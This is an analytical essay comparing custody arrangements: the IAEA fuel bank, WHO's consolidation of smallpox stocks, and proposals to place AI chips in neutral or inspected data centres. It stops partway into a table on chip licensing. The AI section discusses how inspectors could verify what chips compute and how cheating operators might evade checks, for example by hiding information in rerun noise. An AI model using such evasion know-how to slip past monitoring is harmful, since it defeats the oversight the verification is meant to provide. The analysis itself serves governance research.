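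Harvey (2010), in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*, quotes a statement in which the Non-Aligned states, a large bloc of mainly African, Asian and Latin American countries, rejected attempts to discourage peaceful nuclear activities "on the ground of their alleged 'sensitivity'". The IAEA's staff answered that the agency's own Board had classed enrichment and reprocessing as sensitive when it set rules for technical aid.

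Supporters reply that countries do not have to give up anything. The plan the Board approved in 2010 states that members' rights, including the right to build enrichment plants, "shall remain intact", so a country can qualify for fuel and start enriching uranium the next year. Russia's agreement also preserves members' rights.

This answers the legal objection but not the suspicion behind it. Harvey, who was sympathetic to the reserves, thought the critics were right about the motive. The main sponsors do want fewer countries to enrich, and they chose an attractive offer because they could not get a ban. That is not dishonest, and a country can take the fuel without sharing the aim. But in settling for an offer, the sponsors paid for a reserve without getting any promise of restraint from its users. Countries forfeit nothing by enriching, so the bank works only if they already prefer not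 to.

The objection about dependence has grown stronger since 2010. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) describes American power companies as largely dependent on foreign enriched uranium and treats this as a risk. The US government responded by awarding one company $900 million to expand domestic enrichment. A Brazilian or South African official could fairly ask why dependence on foreign suppliers should worry the United States but not their own country.

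The best reply is that the United States has the world's largest fleet of power reactors, while a newcomer with one or two would pay far more per unit by enriching its own uranium than the market price. This applies to most newcomers, but not to Brazil, which already has an enrichment plant.

### Does the market already do the job?

Sceptics think the banks insure against something that hardly ever happens. Rauf, who supports the banks, estimates that the market produces more than 380 reloads a year, while the IAEA's bank holds three. In a proposal that the IAEA circulated, Britain offered its own promise to supply countries that meet the IAEA's criteria, but acknowledged that the market was working "effectively and efficiently". Harvey thought that few countries, or none, might join the Russian reserve because the market was working well.

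The other half of the sceptics' case is that states enrich for reasons a fuel bank cannot meet, such as prestige, industrial policy or the wish to be able to make a bomb. Some simple algebra shows how the two halves fit together. Let *p* be the chance each year that a country's supply is cut off for political reasons, and *L* its loss if that happens. Let *C* be the extra yearly cost of enriching at home, and *S* the yearly value the country puts on everything else the plant would bring. If a plant at home removes the risk entirely, the country builds one when

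S + pL > C.

A bank that would cover a share *r* of the loss lowers the left side to S + (1 − r)pL, so it changes the decision only if S lies between C − pL and C − (1 − r)pL.

This example uses invented figures of $500 million for the loss, $100 million for the extra cost and 0.8 for *r*. With a 2 percent chance of a cut-off, the bank matters only to a country that values the other benefits, *S*, at between $90 million and $98 million a year. Very few countries will fall in that range. With a 20 percent chance, the range runs from zero to $80 million, and the bank could matter to many. A country that puts *S* above $100 million builds the plant in either case. The bank is therefore most useful to countries that seriously fear being cut off and have no strong wish to enrich for its own sake.

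Iran was probably in the last group by 2010. Harvey doubted that a guaranteed reserve would persuade Iran to scrap expensive and fortified plants, and its safeguards violations disqualified it anyway. Yet Iran also had one of the few real grievances about supply, because it could not buy fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor in 2009. The IAEA's bank would not have helped even if Iran had been in good standing. It serves only power reactors and holds nothing enriched above 4.95 percent, while the Tehran reactor needed fuel enriched to 19.75 percent.

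Supporters answer that the bank, like insurance, can be useful even if no country draws on it, and that the IAEA designed it "to be used rarely". They can also argue that it makes one argument for enrichment harder to defend, because a government that cites the fear of a cut-off now has to explain why the bank would not be enough. That is a fair challenge to a country with one or two reactors, but a country planning ten can easily answer that the bank is too small.

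The bank was also cheap. Nuclear Engineering International reports that $150 million covers its creation and 20 years of operation, or $7.5 million a year, and much of that money went into uranium the bank still holds. If the bank had a one in ten chance of stopping one enrichment plant in that time, the expected cost per plant prevented would be $1.5 billion. Governments have spent more than that dealing with the consequences of a single enrichment programme. The sceptics therefore have a stronger case against the claims made for the bank than against paying for it.

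### What would show that a bank changed a decision

A withdrawal from a fuel bank would not prove much about whether the bank discourages countries from enriching uranium, and neither would the lack of one. A withdrawal would show that the supply process works, but the country might never have considered enrichment. If no country withdraws fuel, the bank may be reassuring everyone, or nobody may be thinking about it.

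The United Arab Emirates is weak evidence that the bank discourages enrichment. It gave the bank $10 million, runs power reactors and has renounced enrichment, but it announced that policy in 2008, more than a decade before the bank held any uranium, and nuclear cooperation with the United States was a much larger reward. The bank has not dissuaded Saudi Arabia, whose energy minister said in January 2025, five years after the bank opened, that the kingdom would enrich uranium and sell it.

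Better evidence would come from a country that dropped a real plan to enrich uranium, one with a budget and a site. The most direct proof would be cabinet papers or a feasibility study listing assured supply as a reason. Without such documents, the timing could help, if the country dropped the plan soon after it became sure of access to a bank and nothing else had changed, such as the price of enrichment or an offer from Washington. A country with the skill to enrich would also provide evidence if it lost its supplier, drew on a bank and still did not start a programme. No such case is publicly known. The IAEA could help by asking governments planning their first reactors how they had weighed the bank, and publishing the answers.

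## The consolidation of smallpox virus in two laboratories

A country that exports a tonne of uranium has a tonne less, but a laboratory can grow more smallpox virus from a small sample, much as anyone with the file of a trained AI model can copy it. A laboratory that hands over its samples may have kept others, and counting what it delivered won't show whether it did.

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, faced this problem in the 1970s while eradicating smallpox. The disease killed up to 30 percent of the people who caught it, according to WHO's *Smallpox*. About 75 laboratories still held the virus in 1975. By the end of 1983, only two admitted to having any, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Governments have argued ever since about whether to destroy the remaining virus.

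### From 75 laboratories to two

WHO began looking for stocks of the virus two years before the last natural case, which occurred in Somalia in October 1977. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox* (Fenner et al., 1988), a chapter of WHO's official history, describes the search. Staff wrote to governments and to the directors of 823 virus laboratories. They also searched the medical literature for papers on the virus and wrote to the laboratories that had published them. Of 181 countries, 176 replied. Seventy-four laboratories reported having the virus, and one in Beijing also had it, though China had not replied.

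Most of these laboratories kept the virus because they needed it to compare with suspicious samples from doctors. WHO asked all of them, except its own reference centres and poxvirus research laboratories, to destroy their stocks or transfer them to Atlanta or Moscow, and 57 had done so by July 1977. In 1978 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, asked every laboratory outside the WHO centres to "destroy or transfer their remaining stocks", as quoted by Third World Network.

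| Date | Laboratories known to hold the virus |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 75 |
| End of 1977 | 18 |
| End of 1978 | 13 |
| End of 1979 | 7 |
| End of 1980 | 6 |
| End of 1981 | 4 |
| End of 1982 | 3 |
| End of 1983 | 2 |

In December 1979, the commission that certified that smallpox had been eradicated recommended that no more than four centres keep the virus. The Assembly accepted this in May 1980. South Africa's health ministry was among the last to object. The two remaining holders were the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta and the Research Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow.

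### Why the holders complied

Once smallpox was gone, a diagnostic laboratory had little use for the virus, and keeping it was becoming expensive. In 1977 WHO's experts recommended strict control of entry, sterilised air and waste, and sealed cabinets for handling samples. CDC and the Moscow institute needed more than three years to build and test new facilities, and they stopped all research with the live virus in the meantime. Few hospital or university laboratories would have built such facilities just to keep the virus.

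Fear of disgrace also helped persuade laboratories to give up the virus. In 1978 an accident at the University of Birmingham in England infected two people and killed one, and the professor in charge of the laboratory killed himself. Fenner and colleagues write that the outbreak and its press coverage had a dramatic effect on laboratory directors elsewhere in Europe. Five of the eight European laboratories that still had the virus at the end of 1978 gave it up within a year, which supports their account.

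Nobody paid or threatened the laboratories. North Korea received oil for freezing its reactors, and Iran received sanctions relief for shipping out its uranium, but most holders of smallpox virus had so little to gain by keeping it that a request from WHO was enough. A government that wanted the virus as a weapon had much to gain by keeping it, and the request gave it no reason to comply, so WHO collected the virus mainly from the people least likely to misuse it.

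Tucker points out in *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* that WHO also had neither the authority nor the means to check what laboratories told it. The literature search came closest to an independent check, but it could identify only scientists who had published their work.

A small rate of error matters much more with a virus than with uranium, because one overlooked vial could be enough to start a new stock. Suppose each of the 73 laboratories that gave up the virus had a 99 percent chance of having got rid of all of it. The chance that all 73 had done so would be 0.99 to the power of 73, or about 48 percent. If 73 owners of uranium had each kept back 1 percent, they would together have kept 1 percent of the total.

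### Forgotten vials

Fenner and colleagues report that virologists in several laboratories found smallpox virus after declaring in good faith that they had none. The virologists destroyed it privately or took it to a WHO centre. Two more forgotten stocks turned up in 1979, in California and Tanzania. Fenner and colleagues expected that others might remain in freezers whose owners had retired, and considered this risk "beyond the control of WHO or any other organization".

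The best-known discovery came on 1 July 2014, when government employees were preparing to move a US Food and Drug Administration laboratory from the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland. They found old vials in a storage room labelled "variola", the scientific name of the virus, according to Worthy News' *Vials of smallpox virus found where they shouldn’t have been*. The October 2014 report of the WHO committee on smallpox research states that tests showed the virus was still viable. The United States then searched all its government laboratories and found no more. The WHO report also describes a specimen on display in the National Museum in Prague, but its DNA had decayed so badly that it was unlikely to contain live virus.

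By 2014 the United States had been one of the two official custodians for more than thirty years, and one of its agencies had unknowingly held the virus that whole time. This was almost certainly carelessness, but a state caught with a secret stock could give the same explanation, and inspectors who found a few old vials would have trouble telling whether they had been forgotten or hidden. Syria's undeclared chemical bombs were much harder to explain as an oversight.

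It helped that people who found old samples had little to fear from reporting them. If each laboratory had posted a deposit in 1977 that it would lose over a single missed vial, a director who found one in 1985 would have been tempted to say nothing. WHO gave up deterrence by not requiring deposits, but deterrence would have worked poorly against mistakes.

Advances in biotechnology have also weakened the custodians' control of smallpox. WHO's director-general reported in January 2024 that these advances had made it possible to re-create viruses, so holding the last samples no longer ensures full control.

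### Inspections and permission for research

WHO has far more access to the two official repositories than it ever had to the other 73 laboratories. In 2007 the Assembly told it to inspect both every two years and to publish the results after removing sensitive details. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists eight visits to CDC and seven to the Russian repository since 2009. The schedule has slipped several times, most of all in Russia, where no inspection took place between February 2019 and October 2023. The pandemic probably accounts for part of that gap, but inspectors had returned to CDC by May 2022.

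The latest visit to Atlanta ended on 1 May 2026. Inspectors read documents, toured the facility and talked to staff. WHO (2026) reported that nothing needed immediate correction, but it asked CDC for a plan to follow up on other points. A team had visited the Russian repository in November 2025.

In these safety and security inspections, independent experts judge whether the virus could escape or be stolen. They usually come when the laboratory has been shut down and disinfected for yearly maintenance, so they can see areas that are normally hard to enter, but they do not see scientists at work with the virus. They also do not search the rest of the country for a second stock. In its report on the 2017 visit to CDC, WHO (2018) found that the laboratory met international standards, while disclaiming any responsibility of its own.

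Between visits, WHO depends on what the custodians tell it. One of CDC's freezers for the virus was broken for four months in 2021, according to *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus (smallpox) collection*, a copy of a WHO committee's report. WHO learned from CDC's written notice that stock had been moved that year.

As a safeguard, scientists have needed approval since 1999 from WHO's Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research for any experiment with the live virus. According to Tucker, a project must offer a direct benefit to public health and have a time limit, the scientists must publish their results or a summary, and all member states must have fair access to any resulting drugs or vaccines. At its October 2023 meeting, the committee considered 12 new and continuing projects. A year later, according to WHO's *Progress reports*, it advised the two centres to use as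 little live virus as possible in developing diagnostic tests.

### Forty years of postponed destruction

In March 1986, WHO's experts first proposed a date for destroying the remaining virus, October 1987, subject to approval by another committee. In 1990 a scientific committee recommended the end of 1993, but many scientists protested and work on sequencing the virus ran late. The Assembly settled on 30 June 1999, but a month before that date, under American pressure, it approved three years of research instead.

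India insisted that this research end in 2002 unless the Assembly voted to extend it. The World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) extended it, authorising the "further, temporary, retention" of the stocks eight months after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters in the United States. It set no new date for destruction, which would wait until the research had met its goals. This condition was highly convenient for the two custodians, since they were doing the research.

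The dispute peaked in 2011, when Dawn reported a "stormy discussion" in which the United States and Russia both wanted to keep the virus. According to CPHI Online's *WHO Meeting Decides to Delay Smallpox Demolition*, 27 countries backed the American position and seven backed an opposition led by Iran. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that the Assembly reaffirmed its earlier decisions. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for further research and planned a review for 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The agenda for this year's Assembly listed the stocks only as a progress report for information (WHO, 2026).

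People who want to keep the virus argue that undeclared stocks are the real danger. In the 1990s, the CIA had circumstantial evidence that several countries might have some, possibly including Iran, Iraq and North Korea. They say destroying the official samples would do nothing about undeclared stocks and would end research on treatments. Their opponents answer that each year of storage brings a small risk of an accident or a theft by an employee. They also want a complete ban, so that governments could treat any future possession of the virus as a crime against humanity. The possibility of re-creating the virus has not settled the argument, because each side thinks it strengthens its own case.

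The practical part of the dispute depends on how the two risks compare. Let *p* be the chance each year that smallpox returns from somewhere other than the two repositories, and *e* the chance that it escapes from them. If further work with the live virus would reduce the harm from any outbreak by a share *s*, keeping the stocks lowers the expected harm when

(p + e) × (1 − s) < p, or p / e > (1 − s) / s.

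If the research would cut the harm from an outbreak by 10 percent, keeping the virus makes sense when an outbreak from another source is more than nine times as likely as an escape from the laboratories. If the research would cut the harm by only 2 percent, an outbreak from another source must be more than 49 times as likely. Nobody knows either probability well. But the case for keeping the virus should weaken as the research succeeds, because a fifth vaccine adds less protection than the first.

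The committee's advice partly supports this. People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*, which argues for destruction, notes that by 2019 the committee saw no need for live virus to develop further vaccines and was divided over diagnostic tests. The committee still saw a need for live virus to develop new antiviral drugs. That need seems real, since the two drugs approved specifically for smallpox work in similar ways, and doctors have seen resistance to one of them in a few patients with mpox, a related disease. The research has also helped against mpox, since several countries used smallpox vaccines and drugs in the outbreaks that began in 2022. In 2023 the committee concluded that access to live virus was still essential.

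Even if the Assembly ordered destruction, nobody could prove that the custodians had complied. Tucker counted 451 samples at CDC and 691 in the Russian repository in 2009. Inspectors could check off every vial as it was incinerated, but scientists produce more virus whenever they work with it, and someone could have removed a little at any time since the 1970s. Checking the amounts, as inspectors did with Syria's declared chemicals, would not reveal the loss.

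### Two rivals and no neutral custodian

WHO chose the laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow because they had been its reference laboratories during the eradication campaign and already had the largest collections. Both superpowers would keep the virus, which probably made the arrangement easier for each to accept than one that left it only with the other. But keeping its own samples gave the United States no control over the Soviet ones. Even if each country had stored the other's samples, either could have kept copies.

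The Soviet Union was a very bad custodian. Ken Alibek, a senior official in its biological weapons programme, defected to the United States in 1992. He told the CIA that the Soviet Union had produced several tons of smallpox virus as a weapon, in breach of the treaty banning such weapons, and that a Siberian laboratory called Vector had been directly involved. In 1994 Russia moved its smallpox repository, one of the world's two official stocks, from Moscow to Vector without first asking WHO for approval. Poor security at the Moscow institute was a respectable reason to move the virus, but the new site was a laboratory that Alibek had linked to the weapons programme.

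In *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, Vector's director, Sandakhchiev, agreed with the Americans who wanted to keep the virus. He described Cold War suspicion between the two countries and the idea that destroying the stocks could build confidence between them. Mistrust has instead given both a reason to keep the stocks, since neither could be sure that the other had destroyed everything. The Geopost reports that the US State Department still assesses that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme. The other 190 or so countries, which have no virus of their own and cannot make either custodian give it up, are therefore the counterparty in this arrangement more than either rival is.

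The other countries' legal claim is also unclear. Supporters of destruction argue that the two governments hold the virus in trust for everyone. In 2007 WHO asked the states that had transferred their stocks who now owned them. Of the seven that replied, one said it still owned its stocks, while the other six had waived their rights or never put ownership in writing. None had agreed on conditions for releasing the virus. If a country that had transferred its stocks asked for access today, WHO would face an awkward choice, because each additional group of scientists working with the virus adds to the risk of an accident.

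A neutral custodian would have solved some of these problems. If WHO had run a single repository in a third country, Russia could not have moved the stock on its own, and the Assembly could have had it destroyed in 1999 without the consent of two powerful governments. But WHO would have had to build and guard a kind of laboratory that took the two richest candidates years to complete. A neutral repository would also have done nothing about the tons of virus that Alibek described.

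The present arrangement has survived the war in Ukraine and a break between the United States and WHO. The United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the organisation, and WHO's members have suspended US voting rights for the 2027 Assembly over unpaid dues, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. CDC still admitted the inspectors in April 2026, as Vector had in November. Each custodian has a reason to keep admitting them, because refusing would make its rival's suspicions more believable and weaken its own case for keeping the virus. If one of them did refuse, WHO could report it to the Assembly but could not compel it to let inspectors in.

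## Placing AI chips in neutral or monitored data centres

Custody should suit AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run AI models, better than it suits anything in AI that people can copy. A state that hands over its chips must buy replacements from a handful of firms, whereas a laboratory can regrow its stock of smallpox virus from one overlooked vial. Researchers have proposed holding chips abroad as collateral, putting them in jointly controlled data centres on neutral ground, and gathering them at domestic sites under foreign inspection. No government is known to have tried any of these.

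### How far chips resemble uranium

Building an advanced AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Large clusters of chips use so much electricity that they can be detected, owners can keep other people away from the chips, and inspectors can count them. The chip supply chain is also extremely concentrated.

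*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the best recent account of that supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The paper uses the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, as its unit of measurement. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each.

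They think a site with more than 100,000 H100s, or the equivalent in newer chips, is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

Chips differ from uranium in ways that matter for custody. They are not radioactive, as Sastry and colleagues point out, so customs officers cannot use radiation detectors to catch smugglers. Chips also don't get used up. The 300 kg limit on Iran's uranium stock also limited how much bomb material Iran could make from it, but 1,000 chips can do twice as much training in two years as in one. Inspectors can therefore use a chip count to estimate how fast a state can compute, but not to learn what it has already computed.

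Chips also have a working life of only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues, whereas uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions. If a chip loses 30 percent of its value each year, a deposit of chips is worth about a third of its original value after three years. Hidden chips would lose value too. Syria's undeclared bombs still mattered when inspectors found them in 2026, but a warehouse of processors hidden in 2014 would be almost useless to an AI developer today.

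The largest difference is that an owner can still use chips held on another continent. Iran could not have enriched uranium held in Turkey, but a company can train a model on chips abroad nearly as well as on chips next door. This makes custody much easier for the owner to accept, but it also restrains the owner much less.

### Compute as collateral

Patell and Guest's proposal relies on the United States using the deposited chips remotely. Depositing them would give rivals alarmed by American AI better evidence of US intentions than a costly gesture would, because the United States would lose the deposit only by breaking its word. An aggressive American government would pay for a gesture too, since it would have even more to gain from being left alone until its AI was ready.

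Under their scheme, the United States would house a large number of chips in a country it had little control over. American developers would keep using the chips remotely to train and run models. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

One difficulty that Patell and Guest see in escrow is deciding when to release the deposit. Chips ease this problem because they never need to be returned. Alternatively, the parties could agree to return the deposit a set number of years after American AI reached some level of capability. That would give rivals only a limited period of safety, but they could use it to negotiate or catch up.

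Recovery by force is harder to rule out. If the custodian were ready to destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on a rival, the United States would have to strike the rival and the custodian at the same moment to get them back. This helps, but it is a lot to ask a small country to destroy billions of dollars' worth of American property while the United States is at war with another country. In 2019, American sanctions were enough to make countries hesitate to hold Iran's heavy water.

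An automatic switch would impose a penalty without depending on anyone's willingness to act. Patell and Guest discuss one that would lock or degrade a state's important assets, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres, on credible evidence that the state had struck first. But a rival might fake the evidence, and would gain more by doing so if the penalty were larger. Locking the chips for a fixed period before destroying any would leave time to correct a mistake.

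If an agreement lets the host seize the chips after a breach, the host has a reason to claim a breach falsely, because the chips are as useful to the host as to their owner. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would be worth about $3 billion. A rival that received them would gain computing power as well as money. If the agreement allows only destruction, a false accusation brings nobody these gains.

Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to any of this today, and they do not claim that it should.

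### A deposit that has to grow

The remaining difficulty is the size of the deposit. Since it must exceed the gain from a breach divided by the probability of forfeiture, it must be ten times as large if powerful AI makes a breach ten times as profitable. It must grow further still if the same AI helps the depositor to hide the breach or rescue its chips:

| Situation | Gain from a breach | Probability of forfeiture | Deposit must exceed |
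|---|---|---|---|
| Before powerful AI | 100 | 0.8 | 125 |
| Gain rises tenfold | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1,250 |
| Forfeiture also becomes half as likely | 1,000 | 0.4 | 2,500 |

An honest depositor also stands to lose more. If its chance of losing the deposit through a false alarm is still 0.1, a gain ten times as large raises the required deposit to about 1,430 and the honest depositor's expected loss from 14 to about 143.

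Patell and Guest suggest depositing something that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, but a government seems unlikely to give up world dominance to save them. They also suggest raising the deposit as the American economy grows, which is more practical. However, the depositor would have to keep paying as it became stronger and had less reason to pay. A missed payment would therefore have to count as a breach in itself, while losing the existing deposit would still hurt.

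Chips partly solve this problem because their value rises with the value of AI. If better software makes an hour on each chip worth ten times as much, the deposit may also become worth roughly ten times as much. But the deposit loses value as the chips age, and it matters less as the depositor's other computing power grows. If a state deposits a quarter of its compute and its total then doubles every year, the original deposit is about 3 percent of the total after three years. The 2009 and 2010 plans for Iran's uranium had the same flaw, because they fixed the size of the deposit while Iran's stock kept growing. An agreement on chips would work better if it fixed the share held abroad or limited the amount at home.

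### The neutral data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) describes a form of custody closer to joint control. A third country or an international institution would run the data centre. The state proving its compliance and the state checking it would both inspect the building and equipment, and then monitor them. In normal operation, nothing would go in or out unless both states agreed.

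The data centre would mainly check computing that a state had done elsewhere. One state would submit secret records of its AI work, and the other would submit tests that it wanted to keep secret so that no one could learn to evade them. Because each might fear a raid on the building, Harack and colleagues suggest that each might reserve the right to wipe or even destroy every device with a memory, without asking the other.

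A bigger neutral data centre could also train and run AI models. Harack and colleagues list four advantages of this:

- Inspectors could check the work on neighbouring machines. Sensitive files would never have to leave the building, and hackers would have fewer ways in.
- The checking state would probably trust the site somewhat more than one that its rival ran, however hard the rival tried to be open.
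- A few large sites would be cheaper to monitor than many small ones.
- A state that left the agreement would risk losing the chips it had placed there, so the data centre would also serve as collateral.

An agreement should probably separate the right to wipe the chips' memory from the right to destroy the chips, because wiping protects secrets and leaves the owner with working chips, while destruction is a penalty. If each of two states has a 2 percent chance each year of using its right by mistake or in a quarrel, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one of them will do so within five years. That risk may be acceptable for wiping a few verification computers. It would be a large risk to take with the destruction of a data centre holding a quarter of a country's compute, so a right to destroy that much should depend on agreed conditions.

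Harack and colleagues suggest that states could reassure each other by moving more of their compute to neutral ground gradually and in lockstep. They don't specify what lockstep means, but the weaker state should insist that each side deposit an equal share of its compute rather than an equal number of chips. Suppose one state has 80 units of compute and the other has 20. If each deposits 10 units and loses them when the agreement collapses, the stronger state's advantage grows from 4:1 to 7:1. If each instead deposits and loses a quarter of its compute, they are left with 60 and 15 units, and the ratio stays at 4:1.

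Harack and colleagues think builders could start on such a site immediately, but it would face security problems with no publicly known robust solution. Letting two distrustful governments examine every part of it would make those problems harder. A large centre that its depositors used remotely would be worth more as collateral than a small one that only did verification, but it would be harder to secure because it would have to connect to outside networks. The small centre might be able to stay disconnected.

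### Neutral ground and the November 2026 rule

The host country needs to be acceptable to both sides. Harack and colleagues point out that the host could storm the building even if foreign guards protected it like an embassy. The host could also restrict who and what reached the site. They suggest spreading verification work over several countries so that no single host could extract concessions by threatening a shutdown.

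The operator's nationality may matter as much as the location. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by value of investment. For Chinese companies the figures were 8 and 5 percent, which are probably too low because China publishes less. Both countries have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. Only five countries were found to have both American and Chinese operators: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. The host country is therefore weak evidence of a data centre's neutrality. Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator for about a third of the investment, so the actual distribution may differ.

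On 19 November 2026 the United States brought in a rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the aim was to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipment. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone exporting advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give significant compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule applies wherever in the world the data centre is.

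"Significant" means more than 12 million on a scale of processing performance used in export law. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among linked sites. Data centres that take on Chinese customers after buying their chips can also fall under the rule, and those already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

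American officials evidently see little difference between a chip in Beijing and one in Malaysia that a Beijing firm controls remotely. This supports the claim that a depositor would keep most of the benefit of its chips while they were abroad. In a dispute, however, the chips' location would greatly affect who kept them.

Under the American rule, suppliers would need US licences if Chinese developers used controlled chips equivalent to more than about 760 H100s at a neutral data centre. Washington could therefore close the site to China without the host's consent. A US–Chinese agreement would need an exemption, and China would want one that the next president could not cancel, a protection that the nuclear deal with Iran lacked.

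### Checking what the chips do

Unlike uranium locked in a foreign store, which its owner cannot enrich, chips in a foreign data centre can still be used to train a dangerous model, because the main appeal of the arrangement is that the owner can keep using them. The owner risks losing the chips if it breaks its promise, but someone still has to check whether it has.

Telling whether a state has broken its promise is easy if it promised not to attack another country. It is much harder if the promise concerns which models the state may train, because permitted and forbidden work can run on the same chips. Scher and colleagues list methods that inspectors might combine, including cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and limits on how fast chips can exchange data. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange data much faster than running one does.

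Inspectors could also ask the operator to declare its jobs and then rerun some of them. Suppose a site declares 1,000 jobs and misreports 10 of them. Rerunning 100 at random gives inspectors about a 65 percent chance of catching at least one false declaration, and rerunning 200 raises it to about 89 percent. These figures assume that an honestly declared job gives the same result when rerun. Harack and colleagues note that exact repetition may be difficult with AI workloads, and that a cheating operator might hide information in differences small enough to pass for noise.

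Their own scheme would let a state prove what it had computed without revealing the details:

1. The state runs a job in its own data centre, on equipment that both sides have inspected. The equipment publishes a digital fingerprint of the code and data, which fixes their contents without disclosing them.
2. The state sends the full records in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, where computers confirm that they match the fingerprint.
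3. The other state's tests run on the records. The tests can remain secret as well.
4. Both sides receive the results, and the neutral data centre deletes the records.

No existing system does all of this. Harack and colleagues think that current hardware could support an approximation, and that a few years of serious effort might allow states to verify data centre computing on a large scale. They also note that the method cannot by itself cover a model that uses the internet or other outside tools while it works, because such a model could send data out or bring it in. AI agents now do much of their work this way, so this gap is more serious than when Harack and colleagues wrote.

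### Consolidation at home

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at all mental tasks. Their draft agreement would leave the chips in their owners' countries. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴.

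Under the draft, any connected set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site that inspectors can visit. MIRI's *Summary* compares that amount to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Governments would have 120 days to find and gather the chips. They would submit a register with locations and serial numbers where available, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

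Private owners would keep their property. Large data centres could stay in place, while the owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely. If inspectors could not determine what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

The number 16 comes from the limits on training. At an optimistic but realistic efficiency, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Very few private individuals own 16 H100s.

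This is close to the sealing in place that failed at Yongbyon, but the chips keep working, and a state that expelled the inspectors could exploit them much sooner. On the same assumptions, one H100 performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A site with 100,000 could pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours and reach 10²⁶ in 12 days. North Korea needed about eight weeks after cutting the seals to separate enough plutonium for one bomb.

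The comparison is slightly unfair, because passing the limit would not by itself produce anything very dangerous. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024. Nobody knows how far past the limit a state would have to go to reach superintelligence. This is another disadvantage compared with uranium, for which inspectors can calculate a breakout time.

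Destruction has such a large part in the draft because the warning time is short. The draft calls for chips to be gathered together partly because this makes them easier to "surveil and strike in a crisis of confidence", with the expectation that knowing this will discourage cheating. According to MIRI, the coalition could first demand more monitoring, sanctions or the surrender of hardware. Force would be a last resort, and the attacker would have to limit the damage, explain itself publicly and stop when the forbidden work stopped.

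One serious objection to this is that a register of every large data centre is also a list of targets. Iran has refused to discuss monitoring of its uranium partly for fear of attack. The second is that an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, would be an attack by one nuclear power on another. The threat of a strike may deter cheating, but if it failed, carrying it out could be worse than many of the breaches it was meant to punish.

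Harack and colleagues describe what they call a highly speculative way to monitor chips without revealing where they are. Inspectors would examine a small data centre built into a shipping container and seal it. The owner could then take it anywhere, as long as the container kept sending monitoring data. States might train new models at large, known sites and run existing models in hidden containers. An attack could then stop a rival's AI development without disabling its defences, which would make a first strike less tempting. However, the monitoring data might give away a container's location. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and see when each container registered it.

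The draft agreement's voting rules are also a weakness. The United States and China initially make up its Executive Council, which can act only by consensus, and each can veto the decisions of the technical body below the council. If the United States accused China of cheating, China could block an order to switch off its own chips, just as Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. In practice, each power would have to enforce the agreement against the other on its own. The rule in the Iran deal, under which sanctions came back unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, would be a better model.

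Some chips would also go undeclared. The draft forbids owners to link small clusters, but the 16-chip exemption could hide a sizeable project. Sixty-three groups of 16 come to about 1,000 chips and would have cost about $32 million in 2025. A state that linked them efficiently could pass the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days. Scher and colleagues are unsure that intelligence agencies could find a single site with 1,000 chips, so they would therefore rely on sales records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would also monitor factories and allow limits on annual production, so that ageing would gradually shrink any hidden stock. Ageing is an advantage over Syria's case, though it would take years to have much effect.

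### Licences held by several parties

Custody could also apply to the permission to use a chip, while the chip itself stays with its owner. Engineers could design chips that work only with a valid digital licence. If the licence expired, the chip would stop or slow down. Harack and colleagues compare three ways of deciding who issues it:

| Who issues licences | What happens if the owner leaves the agreement | Main drawback |
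|---|---|---|
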